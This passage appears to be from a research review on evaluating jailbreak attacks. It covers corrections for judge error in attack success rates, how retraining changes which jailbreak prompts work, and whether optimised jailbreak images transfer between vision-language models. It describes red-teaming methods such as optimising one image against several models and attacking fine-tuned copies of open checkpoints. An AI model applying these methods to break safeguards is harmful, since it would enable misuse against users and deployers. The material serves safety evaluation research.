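Judges also make mistakes, which this section has so far ignored. Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy: sensitivity, the share of successful jailbreaks it labels as successful, and specificity, the share of failed attempts it labels as failed.

The observed ASR contains the successes that the judge found and the failures that it mistook for successes:

observed = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

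Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the observed ASR is 60% and the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%, the true rate is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.65, or about 46%. In 1,000 attempts, about 462 would succeed and 538 would fail. The judge would correctly label 438 of the successes and mislabel 162 of the failures as successes, giving the observed total of 600.

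The same judge would distort a safe model's score more. If the true rate were 5%, the observed ASR would be about 33%, nearly all of it error. The judge also shrinks the differences between models, so a true gap of 30 percentage points shows up as 19.5. Correcting the rates restores the gap but multiplies the sampling error by about 1.5.

All of this assumes that the judge is equally accurate on every model. That is doubtful for weak models, whose answers are often hard to label because they are garbled, off-topic or half refusal and half compliance. Suppose two models both have a true attack success rate of 40%, and the judge's sensitivity is 95% for both. If its specificity is 95% on the strong model and 70% on the weak one, the observed rates are 41% and 56%, a gap of 15 percentage points caused entirely by the difference in specificity.

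Chang and colleagues checked how large these errors are on 1B models. For their 150 models, WildGuard put the mean non-refusal rate on jailbreak prompts at 0.528. Two of the researchers labelled 400 of the answers by hand without seeing WildGuard's labels, and settled disagreements by discussion. In the 383 answers used for the estimate, weighted to represent the whole set, the human labels gave a rate of 0.297 and WildGuard gave 0.549. WildGuard detected 97.7% of the answers that the researchers labelled as compliance, but only about 53% of the answers it labelled as non-refusals were compliance by the human labels.

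They used a simpler correction than the formula above, multiplying the observed rate by the judge's precision, the share of its positive labels that the human labels confirm. They estimated precision separately for the two sources of jailbreak prompts, at 0.553 and 0.484. The correction lowered the mean from 0.528 to 0.278, with a 95% interval from 0.230 to 0.324. This method ignores the successes that the judge missed, but there were too few to change the result much. The audit implies a specificity of about 63%, and the formula gives a similar corrected mean of about 0.26 with the overall error rates.

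Precision measured on one model may not hold for another, because it depends on how often the model complies. With the sensitivity and specificity from this audit, a model with a true compliance rate of 5% would have an observed rate of about 40%, and only about 12% of the judge's positive labels would be correct. Multiplying the observed rate by the audit's precision of 0.53 would give 21%, about four times the true rate.

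The corrected mean of 0.278 is still a compliance rate. The researchers counted harmless compliance along with harmful compliance, so it is an upper limit on how often these models produced something useful to an attacker. The real figure may be far lower, partly because a model with 1 billion parameters has limited knowledge.

A judge can have high overall accuracy and still make errors of this size. In an earlier audit covering all of their prompt sources, Chang and colleagues found that WildGuard was 88% accurate, but most of its mistakes were on jailbreak prompts, the ones that matter for ASR. Zhu and colleagues checked 150 answers from each model in *SafeMT* and report 89% agreement between GPT-4o-mini and their own labels. For a model that gives unsafe answers 20% of the time, a judge with 89% accuracy would report a rate of 31% if all its mistakes were false alarms, or 9% if they were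 all misses. Readers need separate figures for sensitivity and specificity to know whether the judge is overstating or understating the rate.

A judge can be consistently too strict and still correlate highly with human labels. In *UniSAFE*, the average of the three judges correlated with human risk ratings at 0.962, so the judges order models and tasks much as people do. But their absolute rates can differ widely. On the task that combines pictures and questions, Show-o's ASR was 1.6% with Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the judge and 12.3% with GPT-5 nano, for the same answers. Show-o2's was 32.9% and 54.5%. Show-o2 was less safe by both measures, but its ASR was about twenty times Show-o's with Qwen as the judge and about four times with GPT-5 nano. The human raters scored only outputs from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen models, so it is unknown how well the judges handled answers from a model as weak as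 Show-o.

### Controls

The most informative control for ability is a harmless task of equal difficulty. For each harmful request in a picture, the researcher writes a harmless one with the same layout, length and number of steps. If a model completes 90% of the harmless tasks and 13% of the harmful ones, it is probably refusing or avoiding the harmful ones. If it completes only 15% of the harmless tasks, the 13% provides almost no information about safety. An exact match is hard to achieve because a harmful request may need specialist knowledge that its harmless counterpart doesn't. Running *UniSAFE*'s pictured-text task with harmless instructions would show directly whether Show-o2 can follow instructions in that format.

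A comprehension check tests only whether a model can read a picture. In a separate conversation, the researcher asks the model to copy out the picture's text or name what it shows, then reports ASR for the pictures the model understood. A safety-trained model may refuse to copy out harmful text, so harmless text in the same format makes a better check. When two models differ in how much they can read, a fair comparison uses only the pictures both understood. Otherwise, the weaker model's rate is calculated from the easiest pictures.

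Neither check would detect a model that refuses nearly everything. Such a model is useless, but its ASR is close to zero, so it scores better on a safety benchmark than a model that refuses only what it should. Over-refusal tests use harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. To allow this kind of testing, Chang and colleagues include 1,774 harmless prompts in their set alongside 4,452 harmful ones. In the situational-safety audit, Qwen3.5-2B mentioned a risk in 45% of the safe scenes, so a test with only dangerous scenes would have overstated how well it identifies risk.

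Correcting for judge error requires human labels for answers from every model in the comparison, and more of them than papers usually collect. Chang and colleagues had about 16 labelled answers for each of 25 groups of models. Their estimates of the judge's precision ranged from 0.01 to 0.89 across the groups. This variation was not statistically significant, but they rightly don't conclude that the judge is equally accurate for every group. Estimating a specificity of about 70% to within 5 percentage points requires roughly 320 human-labelled failed attempts per model.

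People also disagree about weak models' answers. In another set of 1,200 responses, the two researchers used the same written guide, but one labelled 322 responses as harmless compliance and the other labelled 114. When they disagreed over whether an answer was a refusal or harmless compliance, the same researcher nearly always chose refusal. If a paper reports both people's labels from before they confer, along with the agreed ones, readers can see how much the ASR depends on how the labellers separated refusal from harmless compliance.

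## What one trained model can show about a training method

Most jailbreak studies test one checkpoint of each model. If model A refuses more often than model B, researchers usually credit a choice A's developer made, such as the training data or safety training. That explanation assumes that training A again in the same way would produce a model that refuses mostly the same prompts.

Training involves chance. A model's weights start as random numbers, and its training examples come in a random order. A number called the seed determines both, but it doesn't control the tiny rounding differences that arise when graphics cards add numbers in a varying order.

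The finished model adds more randomness when it picks each word of an answer. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that text models switched between refusing and complying at an average rate of 19.4% at a sampling temperature of 1.0, and 7.8% at a temperature of zero. Researchers can average out this randomness by asking each question many times, but they have to train the model again to learn how much chance in training matters.

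### Training the same model again

Chang and colleagues did this in October 2026 with text-only models of 1 billion parameters. They started from DataDecide, a public collection of models from the research institute Ai2. It covers 25 "data recipes", each a pretraining dataset with its own sources and filtering. For every recipe, Ai2 had pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens each, changing only the seed.

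Chang and colleagues then safety-trained two copies of each of these 75 base models, changing only the order of the training examples. They gave each of the resulting 150 models 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times each, and used the WildGuard classifier to label the roughly 9.6 million answers as refusals or non-refusals.

Each model therefore has 3,212 non-refusal rates, one per prompt. The researchers compared two models by correlating their rates across the prompts. Suppose model A fails to refuse three prompts 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, and model B fails to refuse them 10%, 40% and 70% of the time. The two sets of rates correlate perfectly, although B refuses more often. The correlation shows whether the same prompts tend to get past both models' refusals, but not how often each model refuses.

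Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of each rate, so even two identical models wouldn't correlate at exactly 1. To correct for this, the researchers split each model's answers into two halves and correlated the rates from one half with those from the other. If the halves correlate at h, the reliability of all 20 answers is R = 2h / (1 + h), and

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(R_A × R_B)

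When the halves correlate at 0.90, R is about 0.95. An observed correlation of 0.77 between two models with this reliability is corrected to 0.77 / 0.95, or about 0.81.

### Which prompts break a model

The average corrected correlation was 0.984 between models built on the same pretraining run, 0.811 between models with the same data but different runs, and 0.779 between models with different data. A new run therefore lowered the correlation by 0.173, and new data lowered it by only another 0.032. The three averages came in the same order for all 25 recipes. The run thus mattered more than the data, although Chang and colleagues had predicted before the experiment that the data would matter at least as much.

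A correlation of 0.811 is still high, partly because some prompts are easy or hard for every model to refuse. The researchers could remove much of this shared pattern for 1,212 of the prompts, which combine 300 harmful requests with 91 attack templates (ready-made texts that an attacker wraps around a request). They estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both. Models from different runs were much less alike in their remaining reactions to particular combinations of template and request.

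| The two models share | Corrected correlation | After removing template and request effects | Prompt that nearly always breaks one also nearly always breaks the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 | 0.946 | 75.0% |
| Data only | 0.811 | 0.421 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.365 | 58.7% |

In the last column, "nearly always" means at least nine answers out of ten. By this standard, 16.2% of the prompts broke both models from the same run, 6.8% broke all six models from the same recipe, and 0.5% broke 75 models from all the runs. Some of this decline is inevitable, because a prompt has to break more models to count.

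Judge errors don't seem to explain the result. WildGuard counts too many answers as non-refusals, but when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models, models from the same run still agreed more closely than models from different runs. The difference in uncorrected correlation was 0.156 with the human labels and 0.203 with WildGuard's.

Reusing the seed doesn't recreate a model's weaknesses. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more from its original seed, with the same starting weights and data order. The weights differed after a single training step. After safety training, models from these three runs correlated at 0.844 on average, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds than to the 0.985 for the same run. To reproduce a model's jailbreaks, others would therefore need its checkpoint as well as its data, code and seed.

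The data may have had a small effect partly because many of the 25 recipes are variants of the same few web collections, filtered or mixed differently. One recipe keeps only the 3% of documents that a classifier rates as most educational. Its models were less similar to the rest, with an average correlation of 0.647 with models from other recipes. For that recipe, changing the data lowered the correlation almost as much as a new run did. The data might have a larger effect in a comparison of more dissimilar datasets.

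Retraining a model on the same data changes some of its weaknesses, but many remain. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that most often broke each model and tried them on another model trained on the same data in a separate run. These prompts broke the second model 93.1% as often as the first. A red-teamer could reasonably expect a large set of strong prompts to stay effective on a retrained model, but couldn't be sure that any particular prompt would.

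### Which attack works best

Papers that introduce an attack usually compare it with earlier attacks on a few checkpoints. Chang and colleagues' results show that such a ranking can easily change from one checkpoint to another. In pairs of models from the same pretraining run, the same one of the 91 templates was the most successful on both models 67% of the time. This fell to 27% for models trained on the same data in different runs.

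Even 27% is far above the roughly 1% that random choice would give, and the broad order of the templates was fairly stable, with a corrected rank correlation of 0.741 between runs. Picking a single best template is harder because several may be almost equally good, and because each template's score is based on only 5 to 24 prompts.

Larger leads also reversed. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed on 25.3% of models trained on the same data in a different run, but on only 2.2% of models from the same run. Leads of more than 20 points reversed in 8.9% of cases between runs and almost never within a run.

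If VLMs vary as much as these text models, a new attack that beats an older one by 10 points on a single LLaVA checkpoint may not be better in general. In Weng and colleagues' benchmark, two attacks also ranked in the opposite order on MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL. Chance in training is less likely to explain that result, because the gaps were larger and the models also differ in their backbones and training data.

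### How often a model breaks

A developer choosing between two pretraining datasets may care more about how many prompts break the model than about which ones do. Chang and colleagues averaged each model's non-refusal rates over all the jailbreak prompts and examined why the averages differed. After they corrected for judge error, the data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in these averages, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the examples in safety training for 19%.

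So the data had much more influence on how often models broke than on which prompts broke them. The exact shares are uncertain, though, and the 95% interval for the data's share runs from 12% to 70%. With Qwen3Guard as the judge instead and no correction for judge error, the data accounted for only 23% and the pretraining run for 49%.

A researcher with only one model per recipe would often rank two recipes wrongly. Chang and colleagues compared single models from every pair of recipes and checked the results against the averages of all six models from each recipe. The single models gave the opposite order in 23.4% of comparisons, and in 14.8% of comparisons where the recipes' averages differed by at least 2 percentage points.

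The uncertainty in a recipe's average depends on how many pretraining runs the researcher has, and how many times each goes through safety training:

standard error² = 2.7² / (number of runs) + 2.1² / (number of runs × safety trainings per run)

Chang and colleagues measured typical variations of 2.7 percentage points between pretraining runs and 2.1 between repeated safety trainings. Repeating the safety training reduces only the 2.1 term. The last column below is 1.96 × √2 times the standard error, roughly how far apart two recipes' results must be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

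| Pretraining runs per recipe | Safety trainings per run | Standard error (points) | Difference needed between two recipes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.44 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.93 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.43 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.99 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.69 | 4.7 |
| 12 | 1 | about 1.0 | about 2.8 |

The last two rows both require 12 finished models per recipe, but 12 separate pretraining runs give a more precise average than three runs with four safety trainings each. They also need far more computing, since one of Chang and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 745 hours of computing on H200 graphics cards, while safety training took about 30. Chang and colleagues had only three pretraining runs per recipe, so the row with 12 runs was calculated from the formula alone.

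A single model can be enough when the effect is large. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports fine-tuning each model on each dataset with five seeds. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, so one run would have shown the direction of the effect, but it would have given a poorer idea of the size. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds.

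### Changing the safety data

In the main experiment, all the models learned to refuse from the same examples, taken from Ai2's public Tülu 3 training data. To test the effect of changing these examples, Chang and colleagues replaced 110,800 safety examples, out of 866,138 fine-tuning examples, with the same number from other public datasets and left the rest of the training unchanged.

With one recipe, the average non-refusal rate on jailbreak prompts across three base models fell from 49% to 25%, as measured with WildGuard. It fell by 16 and 14 points with the other two recipes tested. The researchers had expected it to rise. All three drops exceed the 9.5 points in the table, so comparing one model trained each way would probably have detected them.

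The new safety data also changed which prompts worked. The correlation between two models from the same pretraining run but with different safety data was 0.558, compared with 0.811 for models from different runs with the same safety data. Nearly all of this drop came from prompts in the WildJailbreak collection, where the correlation was 0.390. On prompts built from attack templates, it was 0.821. The replaced examples included WildJailbreak's training prompts, so the original models had been trained on similar prompts.

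Which prompts break a model therefore depends more on the pretraining run than on the pretraining data, but only while the safety training stays the same. A researcher comparing two safety datasets can reduce the role of chance by training a separate copy of the same base model on each. The result then holds for that base model, and repeating the comparison on a second base model would show whether it depends on the first one's peculiarities.

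All of these figures describe text-only models from the DataDecide collection, trained with variants of the Tülu 3 procedure. None has more than 1 billion parameters, although runs at 150 million and 300 million also differed in which prompts broke them. Larger models could vary more or less. Checking would take a lot of compute. Chang and colleagues cite a project in which each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 A100 GPU-hours.

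### What a VLM version would need

No published study appears to have trained the same VLM several times and compared the jailbreaks that work on each copy. Because a VLM has more trained parts than a text model, such a study would have to vary at least three things:

- The connector's starting weights. Researchers would keep the backbones and image data fixed and train the connector from several sets of random weights.
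- The visual training data. They would start from identical backbones and an identical connector, then train on different collections of images and conversations.
- The backbones. They would use several pretraining runs of one language model before comparing it with a different one, and do the same for the vision encoder. Replacing Vicuna with a Qwen language model changes the pretraining run, the data and the refusal training all at once.

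Combining three runs of a language model with three connector initialisations and two image datasets would give 18 VLMs. The 1B models that Chang and colleagues released could supply the language backbones. Researchers could test every VLM on the same pictures with readable text, but for pixel attacks they would have to compute new images for each VLM.

Retraining only the connector would take much less compute, but it might miss most of the variation. In the text experiment, models that shared a pretraining run had nearly identical weaknesses, and all VLMs built on one Vicuna checkpoint share its pretraining run. But the text models differed after pretraining only in the order of their examples, whereas a connector starts from random weights. Pixel attacks pass through the connector, so its starting weights could matter more for them than for readable text.

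Researchers have already built suitable families of VLMs for other purposes. Most of the experiments in *Prismatic VLMs* (2024) start from a reproduction of LLaVA-1.5 and change one design choice, such as the language model or the image data. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) used four Prismatic VLMs with the same backbones and the same initial connector but different image data. They come closest to the experiment described here, but they tested whether an attack image made on one VLM worked on the others. They didn't repeat a training run changing only the seed, or test whether fresh attacks on each VLM would succeed equally often.

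Some evidence shows how much VLMs' ordinary abilities vary when training is repeated. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points on standard benchmarks for 7B VLMs trained from three seeds. All three runs used the same data order, so the full variation is probably larger. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) describes the variation between seeds as substantial and says that repeating large training runs is often too expensive. In a smaller experiment, *Learning More May Not Be Better* (2022) trained models ten times on each of its vision-and-language tasks. The best and worst runs differed by more than 1 percentage point on nine of the tasks.

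A small lead can hold up when training is repeated. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) compares two designs for models that control a robot from images and instructions. One design led by 0.8 percentage points in the original pair of runs. With five seeds, it led every time, by 0.5 to 1.7 points. However, stable average scores don't guarantee that the same jailbreaks will work across runs. Twelve models trained with one of Chang and colleagues' recipes had average non-refusal rates between 46% and 51%, but models from different runs broke on noticeably different prompts.

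### Several models with the same backbone

Testing a defence on more models helps less when the models are related. Suppose a researcher tests a defence on eight VLMs built on the same Vicuna checkpoint and it works on all of them. The defence may work on VLMs in general, or it may depend on some peculiarity of that checkpoint. Testing a ninth VLM with the same backbone would do little to show which is true.

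If the results of any two models in the group have a correlation of ρ, the average of n results is as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Eight models count as eight if ρ is 0 and as one if ρ is 1. If ρ is 0.8, they count as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.8), or about 1.2. Adding more models of the same kind cannot raise this above 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. Two unrelated groups of four, with a ρ of 0.8 inside each group, would count as about 2.4.

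The 0.8 is an illustrative assumption. It doesn't come from Chang and colleagues, whose correlations of 0.811 and 0.779 compare two models' non-refusal rates from prompt to prompt. Here, ρ describes how strongly the models' overall results, such as the benefit of a defence, tend to differ from the typical VLM's in the same direction. The value of ρ for VLM jailbreaks is unknown and could differ between pixel attacks and readable text.

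Strong correlations occur in related measurements. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a language model that rates the same item ten times. The correlation between ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and prompt, so ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

Many of the standard VLM testbeds share components. LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 all have versions built on Vicuna, and InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 also share the EVA-CLIP vision encoder. Newer models also reuse components, such as the Qwen language model in InternVL3.5. Schaeffer and colleagues attacked 30 VLMs one at a time, but most of the language backbones they list were Llama models or derived from one.

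Models that share parts are still useful for controlled comparisons, such as testing two connectors on the same backbones. Repeating the comparison with an unrelated language model would test whether the result generalises.

Common ancestry is detectable in the behaviour of text models. *PhyloLM* (2024) reconstructs family trees of language models from their outputs alone and places most of the major families on separate branches. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or share a base architecture. The tendency was also stronger among more accurate models.

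Models from different families may not be independent. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated unknown quantities, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.64 to 0.67 by outlier-resistant measures. Errors were not distinguishably more alike between models from the same family than between models from different families. One possible reason is that developers train their models on much the same text, which could also give VLMs with different backbones some of the same weaknesses.

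## Whether an attack found on one model works on another

In 2024, researchers had good reasons to expect that an attack image computed on an open VLM would also work on a closed one. Images computed to fool one classifier (a network that sorts pictures into categories) often fool others. A text attack computed on open language models had also worked on closed ones such as GPT-4, though later research questioned how widely such attacks transfer.

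Early evidence on VLMs was contradictory. Schaeffer and colleagues list 18 earlier papers on image attacks. Four reported transfer, four reported none, two had mixed results and eight didn't report whether their attacks transferred. Most of the 18 tested a handful of models, often with the same language backbones, and they measured success in different ways. Schaeffer and colleagues then ran a much larger test, published at ICLR 2025.

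### Attacking one model, then eight at once

"Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models" attacks and evaluates more than 40 open VLMs, mostly from the Prismatic family. That family has several dozen models, which often differ in a single design choice, and this helps isolate what transfer depends on. For example, if an image transfers between VLMs with the same language model but not between VLMs with the same vision encoder, transfer probably depends on the language model.

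The original Prismatic models mostly used Vicuna and Llama 2. To cover more recent language models, Schaeffer and colleagues trained 18 new VLMs by combining six instruction-tuned language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters with three vision components: CLIP, SigLIP, and SigLIP together with a second encoder, DINOv2.

The attack looks for a single image that makes harmful answers more likely across many requests. When the researchers attack a group of models, the image has to do this for every model in the group:

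maximise, over all images: Σ (models) Σ (requests) log p(harmful answer | request, image)

Claude 3 Opus then rated each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to the person asking), and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0% to 100%. The percentages below are averages of these ratings, not attack success rates. A score of 50% could mean that every answer got a 3, or that half got a 5 and half got a 1. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried LlamaGuard 2 and a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark as judges, but dropped both because the labels often disagreed with their own reading of the answers.

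The first experiments attacked 30 VLMs one at a time, computing an image to jailbreak each. The image worked on the attacked VLM every time, and computing it took about as long whether or not the language model had safety training. The same images had little or no effect on other VLMs, even those that shared a vision encoder or language model with the attacked one. The result was the same whichever set of harmful requests was used, and whether the computation started from noise or a photograph.

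The researchers jailbroke every one of the 30 VLMs with an image computed directly for that model, so strong refusals can't explain why an image made for one model didn't work on some others.

Next, they computed one image for eight VLMs together, and repeated this with three different groups of eight. Each image worked on all eight VLMs in its group, even with requests not used to compute it, but failed on every VLM outside the group. With image classifiers, attacking several models at once often helps an attack transfer, presumably because an image that fools all of them is more likely to exploit something they have in common. But finding an image for eight VLMs took about as many steps as finding one for a single VLM, so adding seven models had hardly constrained the search.

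### When images did transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for conditions that should make transfer easiest. They used nine VLMs with the same CLIP encoder, 7B Vicuna and random starting weights in the connector. The models differed only in one detail of how they learned to use images.

The base model was trained for one epoch, or one pass through the LLaVA-1.5 training data. It scored about 87.5% when attacked with an image computed on that same model. The table shows the results for the same image on the most closely related models.

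| How the target differs from the attacked VLM | Score without the attack | Score with the attack image |
|---|---|---|
| Additional image data | about 15% | 40–60% |
| Three epochs instead of one | about 30% | about 40% |
| Two training stages instead of one | not stated | no transfer |

The 40% in the first row represents a larger effect than the 40% in the second, because the targets started from different scores. One way to compare them is to divide the target's gain by the attacked model's gain:

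share transferred = (target's score with the attack − without it) / (attacked model's score with the attack − without it)

If the attacked VLM started from the same score as its targets, the share is 34% to 62% for the VLMs trained on additional data and about 17% for the VLM trained for three epochs.

The second row is the end point of a gradual decline. The researchers also tested the VLM after 1.25, 1.5 and 2 epochs, and the image became less effective as training continued, even though the data stayed the same. A company that fine-tunes a public checkpoint may therefore get some protection from images computed on the original, but it would be unwise to rely on this, since the image still had some effect after two extra epochs.

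The third row is harder to explain. An image computed on the one-stage VLM had no effect on its two-stage counterpart, although Prismatic's developers say the two training methods give equally capable models. In two-stage training, the usual method, developers first train the connector while the language model stays fixed, and then train both together. In one-stage training, they train both from the start.

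Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in the two-stage version, the connector has already had some training when the language model's training begins, so the two VLMs start joint training with different connectors. They conclude that how image information enters the language model plays a critical role in transfer. This is plausible, but it is based on a single pair of training procedures.

In the last experiment, they each time left out one of the nine VLMs as the target and computed an image on the other eight. These images transferred well, scoring close to the maximum on every target except the two-stage VLM, which again didn't respond to the attack. Images computed on two of the target's closest relatives did better than those computed on one, but worse than those computed on eight.

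Schaeffer and colleagues say they have no mathematical definition of "highly similar". They chose the nine VLMs by their training history, and the two-stage VLM had nearly the same history as the rest. So a researcher can't tell in advance whether a new pair of models is similar enough for the result to apply.

An outsider is unlikely to have eight near-copies of a commercial model whose weights are secret. The attack is more realistic against an open VLM that a business has fine-tuned, because an attacker can download the same checkpoint and fine-tune several variants. The experiment didn't test that case exactly, but the nine VLMs approximate it reasonably well.

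### An earlier report of transfer

Niu and colleagues' early 2024 paper, one of the four that had reported transfer, seemed to contradict these results directly. It described images computed on three versions of MiniGPT-4 that also worked on LLaVA, InstructBLIP and other open VLMs. Schaeffer and colleagues give several possible reasons for the disagreement, most of which concern measurement.

Niu and colleagues counted any answer that didn't begin with a listed refusal phrase as a success, so even nonsense could count. They also didn't report how often the targets complied without the attack. Their success rate for LLaVA was about 25%, roughly the rate Schaeffer and colleagues saw on their own VLMs with no attack. Many of the differences between Niu and colleagues' conditions were around 5 percentage points, while Schaeffer and colleagues saw scores move by about 10 points from random sampling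 alone.

They also reran an example that Niu and colleagues had given as evidence of strong transfer, which asked LLaVA to write a fake news article about a political candidate. Without any image, LLaVA wrote almost the same article.

One example can't refute a whole study, and Schaeffer and colleagues call their explanations conjectures. But it shows why a transfer rate means little without a baseline. The quantity of interest is how much the image adds:

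gain from transfer = target's rate with the attack image − target's rate with an ordinary image

A model with weak safety training can have a high attack success rate with any image. If a researcher reports only the rate with the transferred image, and not the rate with an ordinary image, the attack seems to transfer best to models that would often have complied without it.

### Too many possible images

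Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that transfer fails because an image gives the attacker so much freedom that the search can succeed without finding anything that models share.

They compare the number of possible images with the number of possible texts. The text attack that had worked on GPT-4 chose 20 tokens from a vocabulary of at most 160,000. The base-10 logarithm of 160,000 is about 5.204, so the number of possible texts is

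160,000^20 = 10^(20 × 5.204) ≈ 10^104

The paper puts this at no more than 10^100, which is slightly too low. The images measured 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each, or 786,432 numbers, and each number could take 256 values. That gives

256^786,432 ≈ 10^1,894,000

which the paper rounds to 10^2,000,000. The small error in the text figure makes no difference to the argument, as the second exponent is still about 18,000 times the first.

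Even if only a tiny fraction of images break model A and an equally small fraction break model B, there are so many possible images that vast numbers still break A. A search stops at the first one it finds, and there is no reason for that image to break B too. Many images would also break both models, but a search can find one by exploiting a separate weakness in each, without finding a weakness that a third model would share. This fits the finding that eight models were as easy to attack together as one, and that the resulting images still failed on a ninth.

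The number of possible inputs can't fully explain why attacks fail to transfer, though, because attacks on image classifiers do transfer, and these classifiers have far more possible inputs. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset for classifiers, measure only 32 by 32 pixels, but there are about 10^7,400 possible pictures of that size, compared with the 10^104 texts.

A jailbreak has to make the model produce long harmful answers to many different requests, whereas an attack on a classifier only needs to change one label. That could make successful jailbreaks more specific to each model. But the conjecture doesn't explain why images transferred to a VLM with additional training data but not to one with an extra training stage, since the number of possible images was the same in both cases.

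### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose a different explanation. Two models can give the same outputs while representing information differently internally. An attack on the shared input can then affect both, but an attack on one model's internal representation will usually fail on the other. They argue that image attacks on VLMs behave like the second type. Schaeffer worked on both studies, so the explanation comes partly from the group that reported the original result.

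Suppose network A represents an input as the pair (3, 1) and outputs the first number, while network B represents the same input as (1, 3) and outputs the second. Both output 3. If B's pair is always A's pair reversed, any change to the input affects both outputs equally. But adding 1 to the first number inside each network changes only A's output. A's pair becomes (4, 1), so it outputs 4, while B's becomes (2, 3), so it still outputs 3.

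Gupta and colleagues prove a general version. Let network A compute f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of H numbers that represents the input x, and w says how much each of them counts towards the output. Network B computes the same function, but a matrix Q has rearranged its representation:

φ_B(x) = Q⁻¹ φ(x) and w_B = Qᵀ w

The two changes cancel out, so B's output equals A's for every x, including any x that an attacker has altered. Attacks on the input therefore transfer perfectly. If the attacker instead adds δ to the representation, A's output changes by w · δ and B's by w · (Qδ). The strongest δ of a given length for A points in the same direction as w. The fraction of its effect that carries over to B is then

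R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Qw, if Q is a rotation or reflection.

When Q is random, R averages zero and is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the attack is as likely to push B the wrong way as the right way. R's typical size is about √(2 / πH). For H = 4,096, the length of the vectors in a 7B Vicuna, this is about 0.012, or just over 1% of the effect on A. The chance that at least 10% of the effect carries over, in either direction, is below three in a billion.

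Real networks differ by more than a random rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, and they don't compute exactly the same function. The proof shows that similar behaviour isn't enough for a representation attack to transfer, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is for two actual VLMs.

### Testing the account

Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on classifiers first. They trained ten copies of a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. Pixel changes computed on some copies worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the others. Changes computed for a hidden layer worked on the attacked copies but much less well on the others. The first hidden layer was a partial exception, possibly because the copies still represent images similarly there.

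For language models, researchers compared text attacks, which earlier work had shown can transfer, with attacks that insert computed vectors in front of a request, where words would normally go. They tried the vectors on eight models, in three groups with vectors of the same length. Vectors computed on one model mostly failed to make the others more harmful. This evidence is weaker than it could be because the attack's strength varied a lot between repeats, even on the model it was computed for.

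The same kind of attack did transfer between closely related models. The researchers fine-tuned one 3B Llama model on three datasets and saved checkpoints during training, which gave them 13 models including the original. Vectors computed on one of these models often worked just as well on another.

The 13 relatives also represent the same text in similar ways. Cosine similarity, which compares two models' vectors number by number and is 1 when they point the same way, was above 0.9 for every pair of relatives and below 0.05 for unrelated models. A second measure, CKA, was above 0.99 for the relatives but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for unrelated models, so some unrelated pairs looked almost as similar as relatives.

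The theory helps to explain the difference between the measures. CKA is unaffected by rotation, so it gives a perfect score when one model's vectors are a rotated copy of another's. But in the proof, a rotation stops the attack. Cosine similarity is therefore more relevant, though Gupta and colleagues caution that neither measure is proven to predict transfer.

The most direct comparison with the image experiments used 16 Prismatic VLMs. Gupta and colleagues computed an attack text on two VLMs at a time and tried it on the other 14, without giving any of them an image. The attack always succeeded on some of these VLMs and never on others. It tended to work better when the target had the same language model as the attacked pair, while sharing a vision encoder made little or no difference.

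So text attacks can transfer within the family where image attacks had failed. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the attacks differ in search method as well as in the input they change. The VLMs were also acting as plain language models, with no image to process, and those with the same backbone had started from identical weights. Some transfer between them is expected, because Chang and colleagues found that many prompts still worked on text models from separate training runs. But the VLMs in the image experiments often shared a language model too, and that hadn't helped the image attacks transfer.

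### Are pixels an internal representation?

An obvious objection to this account is that two VLMs receive the same picture, just as they receive the same text, so by the proof's definitions a pixel attack is an attack on the input and should transfer.

Gupta and colleagues address this question by considering what the language model inside a VLM receives. It learned from text, as other language models did, but it receives a picture only as vectors from the connector, which each VLM's developer trained separately. Two connectors can turn the same photograph into different vectors, and each language model learns to use the vectors from its own connector. A pixel attack therefore works by steering one particular connector's output, which acts much like the vectors inserted in front of a request.

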